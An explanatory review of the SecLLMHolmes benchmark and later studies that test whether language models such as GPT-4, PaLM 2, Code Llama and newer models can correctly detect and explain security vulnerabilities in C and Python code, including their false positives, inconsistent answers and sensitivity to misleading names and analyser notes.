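# SecLLMHolmes: can language models reliably identify and explain security vulnerabilities?

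## How did the SecLLMHolmes study test language models?

SecLLMHolmes is an automated test of whether large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can find security flaws in source code and explain them correctly. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test and ran it on eight chat models of the time. The team came from Boston University (Saad Ullah, Mingji Han, Ayse Coskun and Gianluca Stringhini), IBM Research (Saurabh Pujar) and UNSW Sydney (Hammond Pearce). They wanted to know whether developers could use a chat model as a security assistant to check their code. Earlier evaluations had mostly checked whether a model correctly labeled code as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". SecLLMHolmes also checked the reason the model gave, since users have little reason to trust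 a correct warning that comes with a wrong explanation.

Ullah, Han and colleagues released the first version, *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, on 19 December 2023 and answered the title's question with "Not Yet". By the July 2024 revision, they had named the framework SecLLMHolmes and retitled the paper *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. The test design and headline figures stayed the same. "Reliably" makes the claim more exact, because a model can find many flaws and still be too inconsistent to depend on, and the question mark leaves open how long the conclusion will hold.

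A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, has a more formal definition, which requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. A CVE identifier belongs to one publicly known vulnerability in one product, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. For example, CVE-2023-45871 is an instance in the Linux kernel of CWE-787, the mistake of writing outside a block of memory. A false positive is safe code that a tool reports as vulnerable. Each one takes up a programmer's time, and programmers tend to stop using tools that produce many of them.

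### One scenario in full

The researchers called each piece of test code a scenario. One scenario, for example, was a short C program with a CWE-787 flaw (an out-of-bounds write).

The program encodes a user's text for a web page, where ampersands and angle brackets have special meanings. It replaces each of these characters with a longer code. An angle bracket becomes four characters, and an ampersand becomes five: the ampersand itself, the letters a, m and p, and a semicolon. The program stores the result in a buffer, a block of memory whose size the programmer fixes in advance.

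Here the programmer allowed four bytes for each of 32 characters, plus one byte for the terminator that ends every string in C:

4 × 32 + 1 = 129 bytes

A check near the top rejects any input of 32 characters or more, so at most 31 get through. Four bytes per character is enough for letters and for angle brackets, but an ampersand needs five. A user who types 31 ampersands therefore produces

31 × 5 + 1 = 156 bytes

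and the last 27 land in memory outside the buffer. (Twenty-six ampersands are already too many, at 131 bytes.) Such a write can crash a program. In worse cases, according to MITRE's *CWE-787*, an attacker can overwrite the data that controls what the program does next and so run code of their own. The remedy is to plan for the longest possible output. GCVE's *CWE 131*, a copy of the catalogue's entry on miscalculated buffer sizes, has advice for exactly this conversion: make the output buffer at least five times as large as the input. With the same limit of 32, that comes to 161 bytes.

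The program checks the length of its input, which makes the flaw easy to miss. To find it, a reader has to work out how much the text can grow after the check. One of Google's models correctly identified the code as vulnerable, but its explanation was that nothing compared the input's length with the size of the buffer. That explanation missed both the check and the real error, the factor of four. A test that recorded only yes or no would have marked that answer correct.

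Ullah and colleagues describe this scenario as "hand-crafted", but it closely follows an example on MITRE's page for CWE-787, including most of the variable names. If that page was in the models' training data, it may have made the vulnerable version easier for them to identify. It could also have made them more likely to wrongly flag the repaired version, which would look almost identical to an example they had learned was faulty.

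### The 228 scenarios

The full set has 48 hand-written scenarios, 150 edited ones and 30 from real software. The hand-written scenarios cover eight types of flaw from MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

| Type | What goes wrong | Language |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | The program writes outside the memory it reserved | C |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | A user's input runs as a script on a web page | Python |
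| CWE-89, SQL injection | A user's input becomes part of a database command | Python |
| CWE-416, use after free | The program uses memory it has already given back | C |
| CWE-22, path traversal | A user's file name leads outside the permitted folder | C |
| CWE-476, NULL pointer dereference | The program follows a pointer that points to nothing | C |
| CWE-190, integer overflow | A number outgrows its storage and wraps around | C |
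| CWE-77, command injection | A user's input becomes part of a system command | C |

For each type of vulnerability, the researchers wrote three pairs of programs, one easy, one medium and one hard. Each pair consists of a vulnerable program and a patched version of it. A model that answers "vulnerable" every time gets exactly 24 of the 48 programs right, so a score of half is no evidence that a model can tell vulnerable code from patched code.

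Easy scenarios have a single function and fewer than 30 lines. Medium ones are longer, with different library functions and more than one user input. Hard ones have several functions that look harmless separately but together cause the flaw. For example, the easy path traversal program joins a user's file name to a folder name without any check. The medium one calls a standard function that cleans up paths, but applies it only to the folder, not the file name. The hard one has a function named `resolve_path`, which sounds like a safeguard but only replaces spaces with hyphens.

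The 150 edited scenarios test whether a model's answer stays the same after changes that should not affect it. The researchers call these edits code augmentations and divide them into trivial and non-trivial ones. For the trivial kind, they made seven harmless edits to each of 12 hand-written scenarios (out-of-bounds writes in C and SQL injections in Python), which produced 84 scenarios. They gave functions or parameters random names, inserted blank space or line breaks, put stray code into comments, and added code that never runs or does nothing useful.

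The other 66 were designed to mislead the model. In some, the researchers renamed a safe function `vulnerable_func`, or a vulnerable one `non_vulnerable_func`. In others, they changed variable names to "buffer" and asked about buffer overflows. They also added safe uses of `strcat`, a C function known to be risky, and put functions that normally clean up input in places where they gave no protection. Finally, they used a definition to give a dangerous function the name of a safe one, so that a line that appears to call `fgets` actually calls `gets`. A model that judges code by the names in it, rather than by what the code does, will fail these tests.

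For the final 30 scenarios, the team took vulnerable and patched versions of code behind 15 CVEs from 2023. Five were in the Linux kernel, five in the image library libtiff, four in the multimedia software gpac and one in the internet telephony library pjsip. The year mattered because the models' training data ended between mid-2021 and September 2022. Older benchmarks were public before then, so a model could have scored well on them by remembering a published vulnerability and its fix. It could not have done this with the 2023 CVEs because, although earlier copies of the same source files may well have been in the training data, the reports that identified the flaws were not.

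Real source files were too long for some of the models. Ullah and colleagues therefore deleted comments, along with any function that neither called the flawed function nor was called by it, until each scenario fitted into 6,144 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Google's models had this limit, the lowest among the eight models tested. One gpac file went from about 12,300 lines to 117. Later researchers objected that code trimmed like this can lack the context needed to judge it. The CVEs also cover less than the hand-written set, with only four of the eight types of flaw and no Python.

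### The models and the prompts

Two of the eight models came from OpenAI (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5) and two from Google (chat-bison and codechat-bison, both versions of PaLM 2). Three were versions of Meta's Code Llama, with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and the last was StarChat-beta, built on the code model StarCoder+. The paper gives 7 October 2023 as the access date for all eight. It also dates the fixes for 11 of the 15 CVEs to November 2023, so either some testing happened after the access date or those dates record something other than the first patch.

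The answer a chat model gives depends partly on how the user asks, so the team wrote 17 prompts. Nine were zero-shot, meaning that they contained no worked examples. The other eight were few-shot: they included a vulnerable program of the same type, its patch, and an explanation of each. Some prompts simply set the task and others first assigned the model a role, usually that of a security expert. The 17 fall into three families:

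- Six standard prompts ask directly whether the code contains a particular flaw.
- Six step-by-step prompts ask the model to reason before it answers.
- Five definition prompts add MITRE's description of the flaw.

The most elaborate step-by-step prompts tell the model to follow four stages that earlier observational studies found security experts tend to use. The model should first get an overview of the code, then pick out the parts where a flaw could arise, such as a line that copies a user's text into a buffer. Next, it should examine those parts in detail, checking, for instance, whether any input could overflow the buffer. Finally, it should give a verdict. One variant spreads the analysis over several rounds of conversation.

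Every prompt names the type of flaw to look for. This makes the task easier than a real security review, where nobody knows beforehand which flaws the code has, or whether it has any.

The researchers ran all 17 prompts on all 48 hand-written scenarios, for up to 816 answers per model. They used three prompts per model on the edited scenarios, and on the CVEs they used the four that had done best on the hand-written set. Before these tests, they chose a temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In trials that repeated each question ten times, answers varied less at 0 than at the recommended value of 0.2, so they used 0 for the rest of the study.

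### Scoring the answers

The models answered in free text, and the team wanted a test that would run without human graders. They had GPT-4 extract a verdict (yes, no, or no clear answer) from every response and summarize the reason for it in at most 100 words. The verdict was then easy to check because each scenario has a known right answer.

Checking the reason was harder. The researchers had written their own explanation of why the code in each scenario was vulnerable or safe, and they compared the model's summary with it in three ways. ROUGE measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, and a score above 0.34 counted as a match. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts, which another OpenAI model produced, with a threshold of 0.84. Finally, GPT-4 judged whether the two explanations agreed. The tested model's reasoning counted as correct if at least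 two of the three methods found a match.

From these judgements the study computes three rates:

- **Response rate:** the number of questions answered, divided by the number asked.
- **Accuracy rate:** the number of correct verdicts, divided by the number of questions answered.
- **Correct reasoning rate:** the number of correct verdicts with a correct reason, divided by the number of correct verdicts that came with any reason.

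The rates can mislead because each is calculated from a smaller set of responses than the last. With one of the definition prompts, codechat-bison answered all 48 questions and got 24 right, no better than chance. It gave reasons for 15 of those 24 answers, and 14 of the reasons were correct. Its correct reasoning rate is therefore 93%, although it gave a correct answer with a correct reason for only 14 of the 48 questions, or 29%. The accuracy rate similarly leaves out refusals, even though this model declined to answer a quarter of the questions with some few-shot prompts.

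The researchers weighted the three rates equally when picking the best prompts. They picked them using the same 48 scenarios for which they then reported the best results, so those scores are probably somewhat inflated. The CVE results do not have this problem because the researchers chose the prompts using different code.

### How far to trust the scoring

The reasoning score depends entirely on the human explanations. Three experts, including Ullah, divided a random sample of 48 scenarios among themselves, wrote the explanations, and then compared and discussed them. Ullah and colleagues report an agreement of 0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is very high, but the sample covers about a fifth of the set, and Ullah wrote the other 180 explanations alone.

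The researchers tested the automated comparison on 50 pairs of explanations that they had checked by hand. GPT-4 judged 48 pairs correctly and ROUGE judged 43, even though the researchers had chosen the ROUGE threshold that worked best on those same pairs. In a separate check of 100 examples, the majority vote of the three methods was wrong 7 times. The vote may not be more accurate than GPT-4 alone, since two cruder measures of similar wording can overrule it. The samples are too small and too different to tell. An error rate of around 7% is tolerable for seeing large differences between models, but differences of a few points in the reasoning scores mean little.

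GPT-4, which judged the answers, was also one of the eight models tested. This hardly matters for the verdicts, because extracting a yes or no takes little judgment. The reasoning score is more vulnerable to bias. GPT-4 might give higher scores to explanations phrased like its own, and the paper reports no separate error rate for GPT-4's grading of its own answers. However, any such bias would have raised GPT-4's score, so it cannot explain the finding that even GPT-4 was unreliable.

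The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2024, but its reviewers criticized the dataset in a published summary of their review. They called it small, especially the 15 CVEs, and pointed out that 150 of the 228 scenarios were edited versions of code. They warned of significant bias in the measurements as a result. They also thought some of the findings, such as models changing their answers between runs, were already well known. The authors replied that nobody had studied these problems systematically for vulnerability detection. They defended the dataset's size by noting that an earlier study had used only 12 CVEs and that they could choose only from recent cases of the right types with good patches.

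The reply explains why the set is small, but the statistical problem remains, though it is less serious for the edited scenarios than the reviewers' wording suggests. The 84 trivial edits come from just 12 programs, so they are a poor sample of code in general, but they are meant to compare a model's answers before and after a change, and a few originals can be enough for that. The real-world results are less reliable. If a model caught 10 of the 15 real vulnerabilities, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 42% to 85%, even if the 15 were a random sample of real flaws, which they were not.

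## What did the eight models get wrong?

GPT-4 was clearly the best of the eight models in October 2023, but its score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and its answers sometimes changed when the researchers repeated a question word for word. Most of the other models did little better than a program that answers "vulnerable" every time.

### Different answers to the same question

Ullah and colleagues tested repeatability with four programs of medium difficulty: the character encoder described earlier, its patched version, and a similar pair for SQL injection. They paired each program with each of the six standard prompts and asked the resulting 24 questions ten times each. At the recommended temperature of 0.2, all eight models changed their answer to at least one question. Four models (GPT-4, chat-bison, CodeLlama-7B and StarChat-beta) still did so at temperature 0, where a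 model should always pick the most likely next word.

GPT-4 was the least steady of the four. It wavered on 6 of the 24 questions at temperature 0, compared with 5 at 0.2, so the lower setting did not help it. Most of the trouble came from the encoder:

| Prompt given to GPT-4 (temperature 0) | Runs in which it found the flaw | Runs in which it judged the patched version safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
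| Plain question, in the role of a helpful assistant | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Plain question, in the role of a security expert | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Role of a security expert, no separate question | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Plain question with worked examples | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Role of a security expert with worked examples | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first two prompts differ only in the role. The "helpful assistant" role contains no information about buffers, yet with it GPT-4 went from never finding the flaw to finding it eight times in ten. The near-perfect scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence that the models understood the patch, since a model that usually calls the encoder safe will be right about the patched version anyway.

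At temperature 0, CodeLlama-34B gave the same answer in all ten runs of every question, but in 10 of the 12 combinations of program pair and prompt, it called both the flawed and the patched version vulnerable. It distinguished the two in only one combination.

Ten runs are enough to show that a model's answers vary, but four programs are too few to estimate how often. The variation also affects the other results, because the main experiment used only one run per question. GPT-4's scores might shift by a few questions if someone repeated the experiment.

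### Safe code reported as vulnerable

The eight models got between 22 and 29 of the 48 hand-written programs right when asked the plain question. Giving the same answer every time would get 24 right. GPT-4 got 27, two fewer than CodeLlama-34B.

The models' scores differed more with better prompts. GPT-4 got 41 right with the four-stage expert instructions, and 43 (90%) with four of the prompts that included worked examples. Chat-bison's best score was 37 and GPT-3.5's was 36. None of the other five got more than 31 right with any prompt.

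The four-stage prompt helped GPT-3.5 with a short program that read from a file without checking that it had opened, which is a NULL pointer flaw. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered that there was no such flaw. With the four-stage prompt, it listed the two function calls that could return a NULL pointer, found that the program checked only one of them, and gave the right answer. But the same prompt lowered CodeLlama-34B's score from 29 to 20.

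Across the models, prompts with worked examples did better than those without (p = 0.003). The evidence that giving the model a role helps is much weaker (p = 0.1), and the effect may not exist. Ullah and colleagues suggest that a role helps because it "grounds" the model's knowledge and keeps it from inventing things.

Most models did worst on the patched programs, which they tended to report as still vulnerable. GPT-4 also did this on harder code. In a separate experiment on temperature, the researchers gave it two hard pairs of vulnerable and patched programs, one for out-of-bounds writes and one for SQL injection. They tested it on each program ten times at each of six temperature settings between 0 and 1. GPT-4 called all four programs vulnerable every time, so all 120 of its answers on the patched programs were wrong.

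False positives matter more in practice than in a test where half the programs have flaws. Suppose one function in a hundred is vulnerable, and a tool catches every flaw but also flags half of the safe functions. A programmer would then have to check about 50 false positives for each real flaw.

The paper's main example of a false positive is the patched program from the hard SQL injection pair. One function writes a database command with gaps for a user name and a password, and returns it with the values for those gaps. A second function passes the result to PyMySQL, a Python library for MySQL databases. When PyMySQL receives the command and the values as separate arguments, it makes special characters in the values harmless before filling the gaps, so the researchers labelled the program safe. GPT-4 classified it as vulnerable on the grounds that nothing cleaned up the user's input. According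 to Ullah and colleagues, none of the models could follow the flow of data, and they wrongly treated the second function as passing only one argument.

However, the code printed in the paper does pass only one argument. Python turns two values joined by a comma into a single object, a tuple, and `cursor.execute(query)` passes that tuple whole. PyMySQL cannot send a tuple to the database, so the program would stop with an error. That makes it safe from SQL injection, but not for the reason in the answer key. Repairing the call by writing `execute(*query)` would create a vulnerability. The command already has quotation marks around each gap and PyMySQL adds its own, so the doubled marks would leave the user's text outside the quotes, where the database would read it as part of the command. GPT-4's warning was not correct for the code as printed, but it was closer to being right than the scoring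 suggests.

Not every model failed on this program. Chat-bison and CodeLlama-34B each got all six SQL programs right with one of the few-shot prompts, so both must have called this one safe, whatever their reasons. The finding about false positives also rests on other programs, so one doubtful label among 24 patched programs does not overturn it, but some of a strong model's "errors" may be errors in the test.

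### Right answers with wrong reasons

The study calls a model's reasoning unfaithful when its answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. For example, chat-bison correctly explained that a function meant to block command injection stopped only at semicolons and let through other dangerous characters such as "|" and "$", but concluded that the code was safe.

The counts below cover every answer that came with a reason, across all 17 prompts and 48 hand-written programs.

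| Model | Right answer, right reason | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 612 | 14 | 168 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 464 | 40 | 259 | 25 |
| chat-bison | 406 | 32 | 270 | 16 |
| codechat-bison | 368 | 25 | 266 | 21 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 391 | 34 | 358 | 31 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 391 | 34 | 359 | 31 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 381 | 35 | 372 | 26 |
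| StarChat-beta | 398 | 26 | 367 | 18 |

Mismatches make up 424 of the 6,254 answers, or about 7%. Ullah and colleagues list "incorrect and unfaithful reasoning" among the main findings in their abstract, and in the introduction to the first version they say that the reasoning behind correct detections is "often incorrect". But in the results section they write that answer and reasoning align "in the vast majority of cases". The table supports the results section. Incorrect reasoning was common, but it nearly always came with an incorrect answer. When a model gave a right answer and a reason for it, the reason was wrong 2% (GPT-4) to 8% (CodeLlama-7B) of the time.

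Even the 7% is uncertain because the automated scorer's error rate was about as high. The true rate of mismatches could be noticeably higher or lower.

A right answer with a right reason does not always show understanding. CodeLlama-7B got both the answer and the reason right 381 times and both wrong 372 times, roughly as expected from a model that calls almost everything vulnerable. The prompt names the type of flaw, so the model can explain each verdict by describing that flaw. The description is right when the flaw is present and wrong when the researchers have fixed it.

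Other research on language models usually uses "faithful" differently, to mean that the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. A model could guess that a function is dangerous from its name and then write a correct explanation that never mentions the name. That explanation would be unfaithful in this sense, but SecLLMHolmes would count it as faithful. Comparing answers with explanations cannot detect such cases, but the edited programs offer some evidence about them.

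### Harmless edits and misleading names

Chat-bison's first answer was, correctly, that the encoder could write past the end of its buffer. After the researchers added blank space near the end of the program, which has no effect on what the code does, its answer was that the buffer had enough room and the code was safe. Both explanations were about the size of the buffer, so neither can fully explain what determined the answer.

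Ullah and colleagues counted how many answers went from right to wrong after each edit. They tested each model with the plain question, the best zero-shot prompt and the best few-shot prompt. According to the abstract, edits such as new function names or added library calls could lead to incorrect answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4.

With GPT-4's best few-shot prompt, none of the 84 trivial edits turned a right answer into a wrong one, but 10 of the 66 edits designed to mislead did. That is 15% of the misleading edits and 7% of all 150. The headline 17% is probably the average of the rates for the six types of misleading edit. The same method gives 29% for chat-bison and 19% for codechat-bison, the two PaLM 2 models. Their average is 24%, so it is unclear where the headline 26% comes from.

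Misplaced safety functions caused half of GPT-4's 10 errors with this prompt. For example, GPT-4 called a vulnerable version of the encoder safe after an edit added `strncat`, which has a reputation for being safer than `strcat`. With the best zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 made no errors on these safety functions, but the trivial edits caused 12 errors. Worked examples seem to have made the model less sensitive to trivial edits but easier to mislead with familiar function names, although the evidence for the second effect comes from only nine programs.

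Some of the other models relied heavily on names. With the plain question, the function name `non_vulnerable_func` made codechat-bison and CodeLlama-34B each change from right to wrong on 9 of 12 vulnerable programs, and chat-bison on 8. Effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 changed on one program and GPT-4 on none.

The smaller numbers are harder to interpret, partly because there is no count of the answers that changed from wrong to right. Those changes are also a sign of instability, and without them a model can look robust simply because its answers don't depend on the code. CodeLlama-34B, for example, made no errors after the 84 trivial edits with the plain question, but it was also the model that kept answering "vulnerable" to both versions of a program.

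The study also lacks a baseline for how many answers would have changed if the researchers had rerun the original programs without editing them. GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to a quarter of the questions in the repeatability test, so some of its 12 errors after trivial edits may be ordinary variation. But with its best few-shot prompt, GPT-4 made no errors after 84 trivial edits. Random changes therefore seem to have been rare with that prompt, which makes it more likely that the misleading edits caused the 10 errors that followed them.

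The conference reviewers complained that some findings, from both this experiment and the repeatability test, were already well known. They had a point, since the paper cites earlier work by Risse and Böhme, who found that trivial edits lowered the accuracy of specialised vulnerability detectors built on language models. The paper's claim to be the first systematic study is more persuasive for general chat models, which also had to explain their answers.

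### Real vulnerabilities

All eight models gave several wrong answers about the 15 real vulnerabilities. Each model judged the vulnerable and patched versions of the code for each vulnerability, using four prompts. Counting how often a model got both versions right is a stricter test than measuring its accuracy.

For the six vulnerabilities in Linux and pjsip, GPT-4 correctly judged both the vulnerable and patched versions in at most three of 24 attempts. Random guessing would succeed in about six. Most often, GPT-4 called both versions safe. It missed CVE-2023-40283 and CVE-2023-42753 with all four prompts. Chat-bison also called both versions of CVE-2023-40283 safe every time.

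In these six cases, GPT-4 missed flaws much more often than it raised false alarms. It had called all the hard hand-written programs vulnerable, but it did not do the same with real code. Models did flag patched code, and Ullah and colleagues emphasise this error, warning that it happened often and that false positives would "skyrocket" if developers used the models.

The benefit of worked examples did not carry over to real code. The researchers suggest that the models could not apply a lesson from the example to an unfamiliar codebase, even when both contained the same type of flaw. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A short example may help because it resembles other short programs, and it does not resemble several hundred lines of Linux code. The four-stage prompt without examples did best on the real code, but the researchers judged it still not good enough for practical use.

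The sample is small, and the four attempts at each pair are not independent. But GPT-4 did far worse on real code than on the hand-written programs, where it reached 90%. The scoring of explanations can't account for the whole difference, because the difference appears even when only the yes-or-no answers are counted.

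## Do newer models make the same mistakes when shown a piece of code?

Newer models still make most of the mistakes that models made in 2023 when they judge code from a prompt alone. They report patched code as vulnerable, give wrong reasons for right answers and change their answers when the code is rewritten to do the same thing. The evidence comes almost entirely from new tests, because hardly anyone has repeated the original one. The most recent models in these tests date from 2026, but none was among the strongest available at the end of that year.

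### Reruns of SecLLMHolmes

No one appears to have published a rerun of all 228 scenarios, or of any part of the set on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and three small open models (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4) on the 30 real-world scenarios. Its prompts did not name the type of flaw, which made the task harder than in 2023. GPT-4 gave a right answer with a right reason 22% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the prompt included similar vulnerabilities and their fixes from a database, and no model reached 40%. The database covers vulnerabilities published up to July 2024, so it may contain some of the 15 in the test, which could have helped the models.

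A poor score from a current model would count against it, but a good score would be hard to interpret because the scenarios have been public since 2023 and may be in its training data. The model could also have read about the 15 real vulnerabilities, which are no longer too recent for that.

Later test designers have tried to avoid the problem. *SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) uses only code published after a model's training data ends. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) reports 67.5% accuracy on flaws discovered after the models' training data ended, using a prompt that told them to check their first answer. This suggests that the models, mostly older open ones such as Llama 3.1, were not just remembering known flaws.

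### Wrong reasons for right answers

In SecLLMHolmes, few right answers came with a wrong reason. This was much more common in *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) were based on the wrong cause.

The researchers used vulnerable and patched versions of the code behind 114 real vulnerabilities. They also supplied related code from the same project, such as the functions that call the suspect one and the definitions of its data types. They tested ten models:

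- Six standard models: GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.
- Four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

Each model judged every piece of code twice, once with the type of flaw named in the prompt and once without. GPT-5 then compared the cause the model gave with one that human experts had confirmed. The researchers checked 400 of these comparisons by hand and found that GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the mismatches it reported and 1.5% of the matches. If those error rates also hold for the correct verdicts, the true figure is about 29%.

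In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as "good practice". A programmer who followed this advice would have changed the wrong line.

The 2023 SecLLMHolmes test used short programs and always named the type of flaw, so a model had few wrong causes to choose from, while real code offers many more. The contrast in results therefore does not mean that models have become worse at explaining their answers. Naming the flaw helped here too, lowering the share of wrong reasons from 34.6% to 26.1%.

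Many of the right answers were probably lucky. The 2,394 correct verdicts came from 4,560 attempts, an accuracy of 52.5% on a set where guessing would get 50%. A model that guesses "vulnerable" will sometimes be right, but it will rarely name the right cause. For example, when the prompt did not name the flaw, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code but gave the right cause for less than 10%. The 30.3% is therefore partly due to poor detection. Stronger models had the same problem. When the prompt did not name the type of flaw, Grok-4 gave a wrong reason for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts.

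Lu and colleagues sorted the faulty explanations into 12 types, which fall into four groups:

- The model concentrates on the wrong part of the code (one type).
- It misreads the code, for example by losing track of a value or misjudging which lines can run (four types).
- It argues badly, for example by ignoring a check that rules out the flaw or by contradicting itself (four types).
- It invents code that does not exist, imagines far-fetched attacks or pads the answer with generalities (three types).

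Misreadings and bad arguments were the most common errors in every model. DeepSeek-V3 ignored contrary evidence 109 times. Models invented code less often, with 21 cases for Grok-4, although the paper's abstract lists "hallucinated" reasoning first. Errors often came in chains, with a misread condition leading to a false conclusion several steps later.

### Invented facts and unsupported assumptions

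*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Sonnet-5, and Google's open model Gemma-4-26b. Each model judged 64 pairs of functions, with each pair containing a function with a use-after-free flaw and its patched version. Two security experts read the answers.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Pairs with both versions called vulnerable | Answers with claims the code could not confirm |
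|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| Sonnet-5 | 59% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemma-4-26b | 46% | 58% | 22% |

The models correctly identified the type of flaw in at most 16% of the vulnerable functions. In a typical unsupported claim, Sonnet-5 called one Linux function safe because of an "accepted kernel convention" that the function would always receive valid input, though nothing in the code the model was given confirmed this.

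Only Sonnet-5 often cited outside knowledge, such as earlier CVEs. It did so in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results do not support such a high figure for the models in general.

Some of Sonnet-5's supposed errors are debatable. Hu and colleagues count its citation of CVE-2019-6974 as an error because that CVE is a reference-counting defect, not a use after free. But a reference-counting defect can cause a use after free, because a program that miscounts the references to a piece of memory may free it too early and then use it again.

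The same researchers built an automatic auditor called VERA. Errors are hard to find in free-flowing text, so VERA has the model fill in a structured record with four parts: the relevant pointers and operations, how each pointer's state changes along each path through the code, an assessment for each type of flaw, and the verdict. VERA then runs eight checks on the record. Ordinary software does most of the checking by comparing the record with the code, and a language model helps where a check depends on meaning.

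One example is a function that removes an entry from a cache. Its helper function, `cache_remove`, only deletes the entry's key from an index, but an outdated comment suggests that it deletes the entry itself. The main function later frees the entry's memory and then tries to print the entry's name, which is the real flaw. A model that relies on the comment will also report a use after free, but in the wrong place. In VERA's record, the model has to list `cache_remove` as the operation that frees the memory. The software finds no such operation in the code, and also finds that the model left out the real ones.

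The researchers tested the auditor by planting errors in records. The checks on paths, state changes and verdicts caught every planted error. The check for unsupported assumptions, which relies on a language model, caught only 20% to 47% with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

Hu and colleagues then applied VERA to six models, including Sonnet-5, and found errors about as often in the reasoning behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. Wrong state changes, for example, appeared in 39% of both. They conclude that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. But if the errors are unrelated to whether the verdict is right, some of them may be slips in filling in a demanding form. The findings on safe code are easier to interpret. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, while only 37 real vulnerabilities were missed by all six.

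### Misleading notes

In 2023, naming a function `non_vulnerable_func` made several models call vulnerable code safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied the more realistic influence of notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Developers increasingly feed such output to language models.

They wrote their own analyser so they would know which notes were true, and then falsified some of them. A false assurance claimed that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing. The function contradicted each false note. For instance, one false assurance pointed to a check on line 12, but that line contained only `return -1;`.

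The study tested 11 configurations of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). False assurances reduced performance the most. Compared with true notes about the same operations, they lowered the share of vulnerabilities found by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 13 for Qwen3.7-Max. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised `deepseek-chat`'s accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%.

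Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the check, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. The answers fit this explanation. `deepseek-chat` disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. When asked in a separate prompt to check each claim, it refuted similar shares of both, 79% and 76%, so it could usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check for one unless asked.

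The earlier bias from function names worked in the same direction, since the name `non_vulnerable_func` is also a false assurance. The sizes of the two effects are not comparable. The newer experiment used longer, real functions, and its main comparison for false assurances uses at most 83 functions per model. All seven models in its final replication ran with reasoning mode off, and none of the 11 configurations came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Liu and Gao also cite a benchmark by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, although it had only 100 samples.

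Warning the model by presenting assurances as claims to verify did not reliably improve detection. It raised `deepseek-chat`'s detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but the gain on a new set, from 38% to 45%, could have been chance. A separate checking step helped more. The model first compared each note with the code, and the main prompt then listed the notes that the code contradicted. This raised detection on unseen functions from 54% to 66%. For a second model, `qwen-plus`, the improvement was half as large and not statistically significant.

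### Rewritten code and repeated questions

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models could still explain a flaw after edits that didn't change the program's behaviour. They took 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of deliberately flawed code, and removed comments and names that revealed the answer. They then rewrote the programs using a mix of 26 kinds of edit, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs, but kept the lines that caused the flaw.

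The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine the share of flaws a model found for the right reason with the share of its reports that were correct.

| Model | Type of flaw not named: original → rewritten | Type of flaw named: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 → 23 | 96 → 80 |
| Grok-4 | 69 → 24 | 93 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 → 58 | 87 → 71 |
| QwQ-32B | 89 → 72 | 89 → 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 → 24 | 51 → 58 |
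| Average of all ten models | 53 → 27 | 62 → 48 |

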